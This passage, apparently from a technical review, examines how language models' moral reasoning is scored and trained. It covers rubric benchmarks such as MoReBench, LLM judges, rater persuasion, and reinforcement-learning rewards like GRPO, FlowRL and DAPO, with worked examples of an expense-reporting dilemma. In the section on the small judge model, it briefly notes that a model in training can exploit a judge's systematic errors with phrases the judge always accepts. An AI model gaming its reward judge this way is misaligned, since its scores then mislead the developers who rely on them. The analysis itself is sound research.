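The blend now scores lowest, but only because of the contradiction criterion. Without that criterion, the scores would be 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, and the blend would beat A's reason alone. A rubric can therefore catch incoherence that the other measures can't, if its writer thinks to include a criterion for it.

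The list still gets the best score, even though it never reaches a conclusion. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so the researchers also report a second score, which is the model's average score times 1,000, divided by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that averages 0.70 with 2,000-character answers drops to 0.35. This discourages padding, but it also penalises a model for answers that need the space to explain four groups' reasons properly.

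Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether each answer meets each criterion. To test this judge, two experts independently checked answers from three models on 100 scenarios. The experts agreed well (0.75 after correcting for chance). The researchers compared the judge with one randomly chosen expert on 7,176 decisions. The judge's lowest F1 score for any model or scenario type was 76.3 out of 100. GPT-5 reached 77.5 but cost about 80 times as much.

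The judge makes a fair number of errors, although some must be in cases where the two experts also disagreed. Errors on single criteria partly cancel out over a whole rubric, unless the judge consistently misreads a certain kind of answer.

The researchers mainly scored the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering. The models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about connecting and weighing considerations logically. Their scores barely correlated with their results on mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

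### Whether the rubrics favour one conclusion

A single reference favours its writer's verdict. To test whether their rubrics share this bias, the researchers chose 30 scenarios. For each one, a group of six experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments of about 500 words each for a randomly assigned conclusion. A second group of five then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion.

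The rubrics separated the three levels of quality. High-quality arguments averaged 0.53 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56). The researchers infer that their rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

If that is true, the rubrics have the property that a single reference lacks, and good arguments from Groups A and D in the expense case could both score well. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the conclusions were assigned at random. Suppose every rubric favoured one of the two conclusions by 0.20. The first group would have argued for the favoured conclusion in about half of the scenarios, and the second group in the other half. The advantages would cancel, and both groups would have roughly the same average even though every rubric was biased.

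The result therefore mainly shows that the two groups of experts wrote about equally well. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.03, so the real gap could still be several points. A better test would look at each scenario separately. If the rubrics are fair, arguments for opposite conclusions should differ in score no more than two experts' arguments for the same conclusion.

The test also gives a rough human baseline for the benchmark. Good arguments by trained philosophers earned only a little over half of the available credit, so a model that scores 0.60 isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

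### What a rubric omits when experts disagree

The second expert on each rubric was instructed to remove any criterion that assumes something "a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with". This stops one expert's opinions from deciding the score, but it also removes the points the experts disagree on.

In the expense case, the criterion "states that reporting her would be wrong if nobody were hurt" expresses Group B's condition, which Group A rejects. A reviewer would have to delete the criterion or weaken it to "considers whether anybody is hurt". Good explanations from both groups could meet the weaker criterion, so the rubric couldn't show which principle a model follows or what it would conclude about the travel-budget version.

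Some criteria still favor some moral views over others. The Himalayan rubric subtracts three points for claiming that one option is "universally the correct option". Someone who thinks a leader must never risk a climber's life for research could lose those points for sincerely stating that principle. Group A's phrase "whoever gains or loses" might lose points under a similar criterion.

Experts can also accept the same criteria but disagree about the weights. If a second expert gave harm, speaking to the friend and loyalty a weight of 1 instead of 2, the list would no longer score higher than A's reason alone, since both would get 9/12, or 0.75. The published score uses only the final weights, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on who set them.

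The experts' agreement of 0.75 covers only whether an answer met a criterion, so it doesn't measure either problem. Experts could agree on that while thinking the criterion didn't belong in the rubric. To measure that disagreement, researchers could have several experts independently write complete rubrics for the same scenario, then score the same answers with each rubric. A wide range of scores would itself be useful information about the case. The pool of experts matters too. Most of the 53 lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and about three quarters were men.

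### The reply to MoReBench

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. When they had models write rubrics themselves, they found that the models could name most of the experts' points when asked to be thorough. They also claim that many of the experts' criteria are too hard to meet.

To show this, they paired experts' criteria with models' criteria that made much the same point, and scored the same answer against both. Over 5,181 pairs, the answers met 81.4% of the experts' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. In one scenario, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. The answer failed the expert's criterion, which required it to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog. It passed the model's criterion, which only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether the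 setting was suitable.

Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against the rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. GPT-5.4 rejected and rewrote many of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the new versions, and 44% of the criteria changed. One original criterion required the answer to mention the bad precedent that ignoring a therapist's advice would set. The new version requires it to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating.

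| | Original criteria | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 63.4 and 75.1 | 84.2 and 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters | 69.7 | 89.0 |

The complaint about specificity has some merit, because Zhu and Lazar applied the benchmark's own rule. Three models from different companies each flagged the experts' criteria as breaking that rule at a higher rate than model-written criteria. However, the three models unanimously rejected only 24% of the experts' criteria in a sample, so the 44% figure may be too high. The models might also be biased toward model-written text.

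The rise in scores is harder to interpret. A more general criterion is easier to meet, so the scores had to rise whether or not the original criteria were unfair. Zhu and Lazar take the high scores of small models as evidence that these models reason well too, but the rewritten criteria may no longer separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Rescoring the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality arguments with the rewritten criteria would help decide between these explanations.

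Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the experts' did (5,748 against 2,542). But 2,559 of the models' points were about framing and practical judgment, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. On consequences and harm, the models had slightly fewer unique points than the experts (878 against 917). Many of the models' extra points are therefore advice about how to reason, which Zhu and Lazar acknowledge may not count as moral considerations.

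The reply makes it hard to read a score of 60 or 70 as a sign of poor moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is good. Zhu and Lazar accept that such rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows coherently from the considerations before it, which is where the blend fails. Rewriting criteria to be more general also creates a problem when annotators conflict, because it removes conditions like Group B's.

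### How explanations influence the people who rate them

Researchers could ask people to rate explanations directly, without references or rubrics, but reading an explanation can change what the rater thinks about the case. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with everyday questions, such as where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private.

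The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from two datasets and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People then read one or both arguments and rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument. The table gives the change in the average rating, first for questions about social situations and then for general common-sense questions.

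| What people read | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Argument against it | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a full point, although it added no new facts. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers slightly less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when somebody argued for the obvious. Part of these changes could come from comparing with ratings from an earlier study, but that can't explain the differences between arguments for and against an answer. For example, people rated wrong answers about 0.9 points higher after reading an argument for them than after reading one against.

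These were common-sense questions, and all the raters lived in the United States. People may hold moral verdicts more firmly than common-sense answers, or they may be easier to persuade where no answer is clearly correct. In the forum experiment, people changed their verdicts after seeing only how others had voted, which suggests that moral judgments can shift too.

A high rating for a model's explanation may mean that the rater already accepted the reason, or that the explanation persuaded them as they read it. The human checks of ValuePrism have the same ambiguity, because crowdworkers judged considerations that GPT-4 had already explained. A rater from Group D who reads a fluent version of Group A's reason might call it convincing, and the researcher would then overestimate how well the model represents people like that rater.

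Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting each rater's verdict and reason before showing the model's. They can then ask a narrower question, such as whether the explanation expresses the rater's reason. Showing arguments on both sides isn't enough, since the ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points when people read both. Replacing people with language models doesn't help either, because the 17 models Palta and colleagues tested also changed their ratings after reading the arguments. Arguments against an answer affected the OpenAI models' ratings more than people's.

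## Rewarding moral reasoning with a shared rubric

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it. The model writes its own answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and *reinforcement learning* makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer doesn't have to choose one annotator's rationale as the target text, but the same criteria apply to everyone's reasoning.

### From criteria to a reward

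Reinforcement learning works most easily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that such a check is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the correct one. Adding criteria extends the method to questions without a checkable answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls this the more demanding use of rubrics.

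The model writes several answers to a case, a judge model marks which criteria each answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the answer's reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, took their criteria from *MoReBench* and used the reward

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|},$$

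where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $j_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward runs from −1 to 1.

The invented rubric for the expense case gives 3 points each for honesty and a clear conclusion, and 2 points each for harm to colleagues, speaking to the friend first, and loyalty. It subtracts 3 points for self-contradiction. The table shows the scores for each group's rationale, the list, the blend, and a new answer, the *compromise*: "Honesty and her colleagues' losses favour telling the employer, and loyalty counts against it. Speak to her first, and tell the employer if she doesn't stop."

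| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Group A's | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Group B's | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Group C's | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Group D's | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Blend | 8/12 − 3/3 = −0.33 |
| List | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Compromise | 12/12 = 1.00 |

The blend does much worse under the benchmark's own rule, scoring 0.53, because the formula totals the negative criteria separately and this rubric has only one. In *MoReBench*, fewer than one in ten criteria are negative, or about two per scenario, so a single fault can lower an answer's score by roughly half of the maximum credit.

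Group C's rationale gets a higher reward than Group A's because it mentions two considerations. Fewer annotators hold it, but the formula doesn't take that number into account.

### Maximising a reward or matching it

*Reward-maximizing* methods look for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. GRPO, a common method of this kind, makes answers more likely if their reward is above their group's average and less likely otherwise. If the seven answers in the table formed one group, the average would be 0.49, so the first update would make the rationales of Groups B and D less likely. As the average rose, later updates would do the same to those of Groups A and C.

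*Distribution-matching* methods spread probability over many answers, with more for the better ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train towards

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(x,y)),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the model favours higher rewards. The table shows what each objective would ideally produce if the starting model gave all seven answers equal probability.

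| Answer | Annotators | Maximising, no penalty | Matching, β = 2 | Matching, β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 30% | 0% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Group B's | 30% | 0% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Group C's | 20% | 0% | 16% | 0.7% |
| Group D's | 20% | 0% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Blend | 0% | 0% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| List | 0% | 0% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Compromise | 0% | 100% | 31% | 97.0% |

Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15, which makes matching the reward almost the same as maximising it. They also rescale the rewards within each group of answers, which in this example would concentrate the probability even further.

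The two kinds of method are closely related in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the optimal solution to the first objective with the penalty included as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\lambda)$, rescaled to sum to one. This is FlowRL's target with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A weak penalty therefore also gives a concentrated target, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings have this effect.

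Neither target is the distribution of the annotators' reasons, or even of their verdicts. If the compromise ended by advising against telling the employer, it would still earn 1.00, and the model would have two top answers with opposite conclusions. Any split between them would earn the same average reward, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained only to maximise reward routinely settle on a few of the good answers.

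FlowRL's target would keep whatever split the starting model had, perhaps nine to one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, so common answers would get less reward and the split would become even. The annotators split six to four, but none of these methods receives that ratio.

### The comparison on MoReBench

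Zhang and colleagues expected distribution matching to suit moral questions, since several answers may be defensible. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the benchmark's public scenarios and on MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 examples that require reasoning within a named ethical theory. Using GPT-5 to mark every answer would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate GPT-5's marks.

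FlowRL was the only distribution-matching method in the test. The table gives the average score when each model writes one answer per scenario.

| Training | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
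| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO scored highest in all four columns, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't need methods that preserve diversity. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ in three. Zhu and colleagues had also found FlowRL better than those three methods on mathematics, but they didn't compare it with DAPO. The new evidence against needing to preserve diversity therefore comes mostly from DAPO's results.

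On the public set with Qwen, DAPO leads GRPO by 0.13 and FlowRL by 0.07, although DAPO and GRPO both maximise reward. DAPO's advantage may come from other features, such as how it selects training samples, which a distribution-matching method could perhaps adopt. FlowRL also trains a small network alongside the model. *GFlowRL* (2026) replaces this network because it became unstable with very large models.

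The scores don't measure variety either. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the scores of eight answers per scenario, but a model gets the same average for repeating one good answer eight times as for writing eight different ones of equal quality. Preserving more points of view therefore wouldn't raise FlowRL's score.

The small judge is another weak point. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the public set and only 69% on the theory set. If those figures refer to single criteria, the judge would mark about three of the 23 criteria in a typical public rubric differently from GPT-5. Random errors would mostly slow training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones, for example by using phrases the judge always accepts. Zhang and colleagues don't say which judge gave the final scores, or whether they tested the models on scenarios outside the training data. If the small judge also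 gave the final scores, part of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that judge.

### Why high-scoring moral answers look alike

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues took 500 high-reward answers to each of several questions, converted them to embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, the answers to mathematical questions form several clusters, while those to moral questions fall in one region. They infer that good moral reasoning is less varied than good mathematical reasoning.

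However, the two kinds of question were also rewarded differently. A mathematical reward usually depends only on the final answer, while the moral rubric scores the reasoning. *MoReBench* told its experts to cover all the important considerations in a scenario. About 39% of the criteria assess whether the answer identifies a consideration or an assumption, and another 24% assess how it integrates them.

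A shared rubric makes answers resemble each other because it rewards them for covering the same considerations. In the expense case, any answer with a reward above 0.75 must consider honesty, reach a conclusion and cover at least two of the other three considerations, which none of the annotators' rationales does.

A fairer comparison would give both subjects the same kind of reward. Researchers could score moral answers only on whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, then see whether the highest-scoring answers still cluster. They would also need a better measure than the plot, because embeddings could place Group A's and Group C's opposed remarks about honesty close together.

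An example from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. In it, a brand gives a fashion blogger a poor-quality dress and offers her career opportunities in exchange for a positive review. The researchers print two answers from each of three trained models, one of them trained with FlowRL. All six answers list the pros and cons of two options, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private conversation with the brand. The researchers call this "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity". Either training with the reward produced the same template in every model, or the models already used the template and the reward did not discourage it.

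The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a small model's score on a moral rubric without a mechanism for diversity. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, draws roughly this narrower conclusion. Its abstract states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant", and that the need for diversity-preserving methods depends on the rewards an evaluator creates. That seems right, but the study measured variety among high-scoring answers, not whether the answers represent a population's reasons. Testing that would require comparing shares of reasons, as Machidon and colleagues did.

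### The answer that wins the expense case

The compromise gets full marks, and it resembles the advice to the blogger. It mentions every group's main consideration but reproduces no group's rationale. It counts losses, which Group A ignores, leaves out Group B's condition, and overrides the loyalty that Group D puts first. It comes closest to Group C's rationale because it recommends a frank talk, but as a sensible first step rather than something honesty requires.

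In the travel-budget version, the model could write that no colleague loses money and then give the same advice. It would still get full marks under the rubric, although most of the annotators would now disapprove of telling the employer.

Adding a criterion for Group B's condition wouldn't help if both groups had to share one weight for it. Group B might give it +3 and Group A −3. The average would be zero, so the shared reward wouldn't reflect the condition they disagree about. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* simulated this problem with two groups that had opposite preferences about five attributes. A single reward fitted to both had weights close to zero. Its squared error was only 0.008 for the combined preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, so the combined error didn't show how much worse the reward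 fit each group.

### Rewards that allow for several views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used ValuePrism to build a reward for presenting several views in one answer. The reward adds the share of reference perspectives that the answer covers, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct, and a small bonus for format. Each reference can match only one perspective in the answer, so repeating a point in new words earns nothing extra.

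On an automatic test of coverage, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without such a request. Fu and colleagues call the references human, although they come from GPT-4's lists. The researchers also used a language model to bring every situation up to at least five perspectives, which risks false balance in one-sided cases. In the expense case, the list would earn a higher reward than the compromise, which makes a single recommendation.

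An and Du's *MoralReason* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a named ethical framework. Its dataset adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios. A model trained this way could probably distinguish Group B, who judge by consequences, from Group A. But Groups A and C both appeal to a duty of honesty, so the label "deontological" might not separate them.

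In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded the quality of arguments without a case-specific rubric. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Gemma model argue each one from five ethical frameworks. For each framework, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged them in pairs, and these judgments served as the reward.

| Test | Before training | After training |
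|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but did not improve on the measures of moral judgment. It also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Group B's rationale depends on an "if", so a reward that favours this style might discourage conditions like theirs. However, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't test that, and words such as "might" also became more common.

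Preserving a population's split of opinion requires data on how many people hold each view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aligns a model's answers with measured distributions of human values for each question. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward with several reward functions, each of which trains a different model. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 60% of the reward functions should score it higher.

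This could preserve the disagreement between Groups A and B, but only if the annotators compare answers with different reasons and not just bare verdicts.
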